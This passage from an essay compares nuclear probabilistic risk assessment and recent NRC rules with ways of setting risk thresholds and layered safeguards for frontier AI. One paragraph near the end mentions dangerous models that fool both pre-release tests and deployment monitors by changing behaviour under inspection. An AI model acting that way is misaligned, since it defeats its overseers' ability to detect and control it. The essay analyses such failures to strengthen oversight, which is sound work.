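### The rules in 2025 and 2026

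US regulation is starting to rely more on such numbers. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on realistic risks. In March 2026, the NRC finalized Part 53, a risk-informed licensing framework for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

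On July 1, the NRC followed with a broader proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let plants use quantitative risk results to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk, and let them propose risk-informed alternatives to some fixed requirements. Draft guidance issued with it would use numerical thresholds to decide which events a reactor's design must withstand and which count as beyond the design.

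The proposal also covers fuel enriched above 5% uranium-235. In slides about that work, the NRC describes reviving the transition break size, which it had shelved, and drafting guidance on whether the size applies to a particular plant.

These changes make disputed frequencies more important, since a fixed requirement to survive the largest break applies however rare the break is. They may also require more data than exists. The record of 20,000 reactor-years could support a threshold of 1 in 1,000 per year, but a "data-backed" threshold for complete pipe breaks below about 1 in 6,700, such as 1 in a million, would have to rely on models and expert judgment.

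### What carries over to AI

Some AI researchers want to borrow these methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes that assessors trace the paths from an AI system to harm, estimate bands of likelihood and severity for each path, and write down their assumptions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung are more cautious in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They want companies to define how much risk is too much, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set limits on AI capabilities, which are easier to measure, and relying mainly on those limits to make decisions.

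Narayanan and Kapoor object that extinction forecasts lack both similar past events and a tested theory. Nuclear engineers have some of both, so nuclear safety is only partly comparable to AI. Even when nobody has seen a large pipe break, engineers have seen many cracks and leaks, and they understand how cracks grow. Many of the NRC's panelists considered the number of cracks and leaks a good guide to the risk of a larger break. Forecasters don't agree on an equivalent for AI, since the two sides of the adversarial collaboration would draw opposite conclusions from deadly AI incidents.

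For such cases, Lewis and colleagues advise mapping the accident sequences anyway, stating the limits of knowledge, and avoiding precise numbers for what nobody can quantify. An AI company could do this today. An event tree for a dangerous model could branch on whether tests detect it, whether monitoring catches it in use, and whether people can shut it down in time. The tree would help find safeguards that could fail together, even if every probability in it were disputed.

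Defense in depth also applies to AI. Suppose safeguards would prevent more than 98% of the harm from releasing a dangerous model. The cost ratio then falls from 50 to below 1, the break-even probability rises above 50%, and release is the better choice at every prior from 0.38% to 50%. The evaluators no longer have to agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous, but they do have to agree that the safeguards are this effective. This may be easier to test, because researchers can assume that a model is dangerous and measure how much harm it could still do with the safeguards in place.

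The same caution applies to AI safeguards as to the two pumps. If a test misses 20% of dangerous models and a monitor misses 10%, only 2% get past both if the two fail independently. But if every model that can fool the monitor can also fool the test, 10% get past both. Nuclear engineers don't face exactly this problem, because a cracked pipe doesn't change its behavior to pass an inspection.

AI forecasters could also adopt parts of the SSHAC process, especially the separation between defending one's own view and describing the range of informed views. It probably wouldn't produce agreement, since a similar exercise in the adversarial collaboration barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. The rule for outliers would also be hard to apply, because it requires a panel to recognize when someone lacks solid data or reasoning, and each side in the AI dispute thinks the other lacks them.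 The result would depend, too, on whether the "informed community" meant AI researchers, superforecasters or the safety staff of AI companies.

The regulator may be the hardest part of nuclear safety to copy for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a license, demand a plant's records and apply the same numerical limit to every company. If an AI company chooses its own limit, experts and method of averaging their estimates, it can change any of these after seeing which choices would let it release the model.
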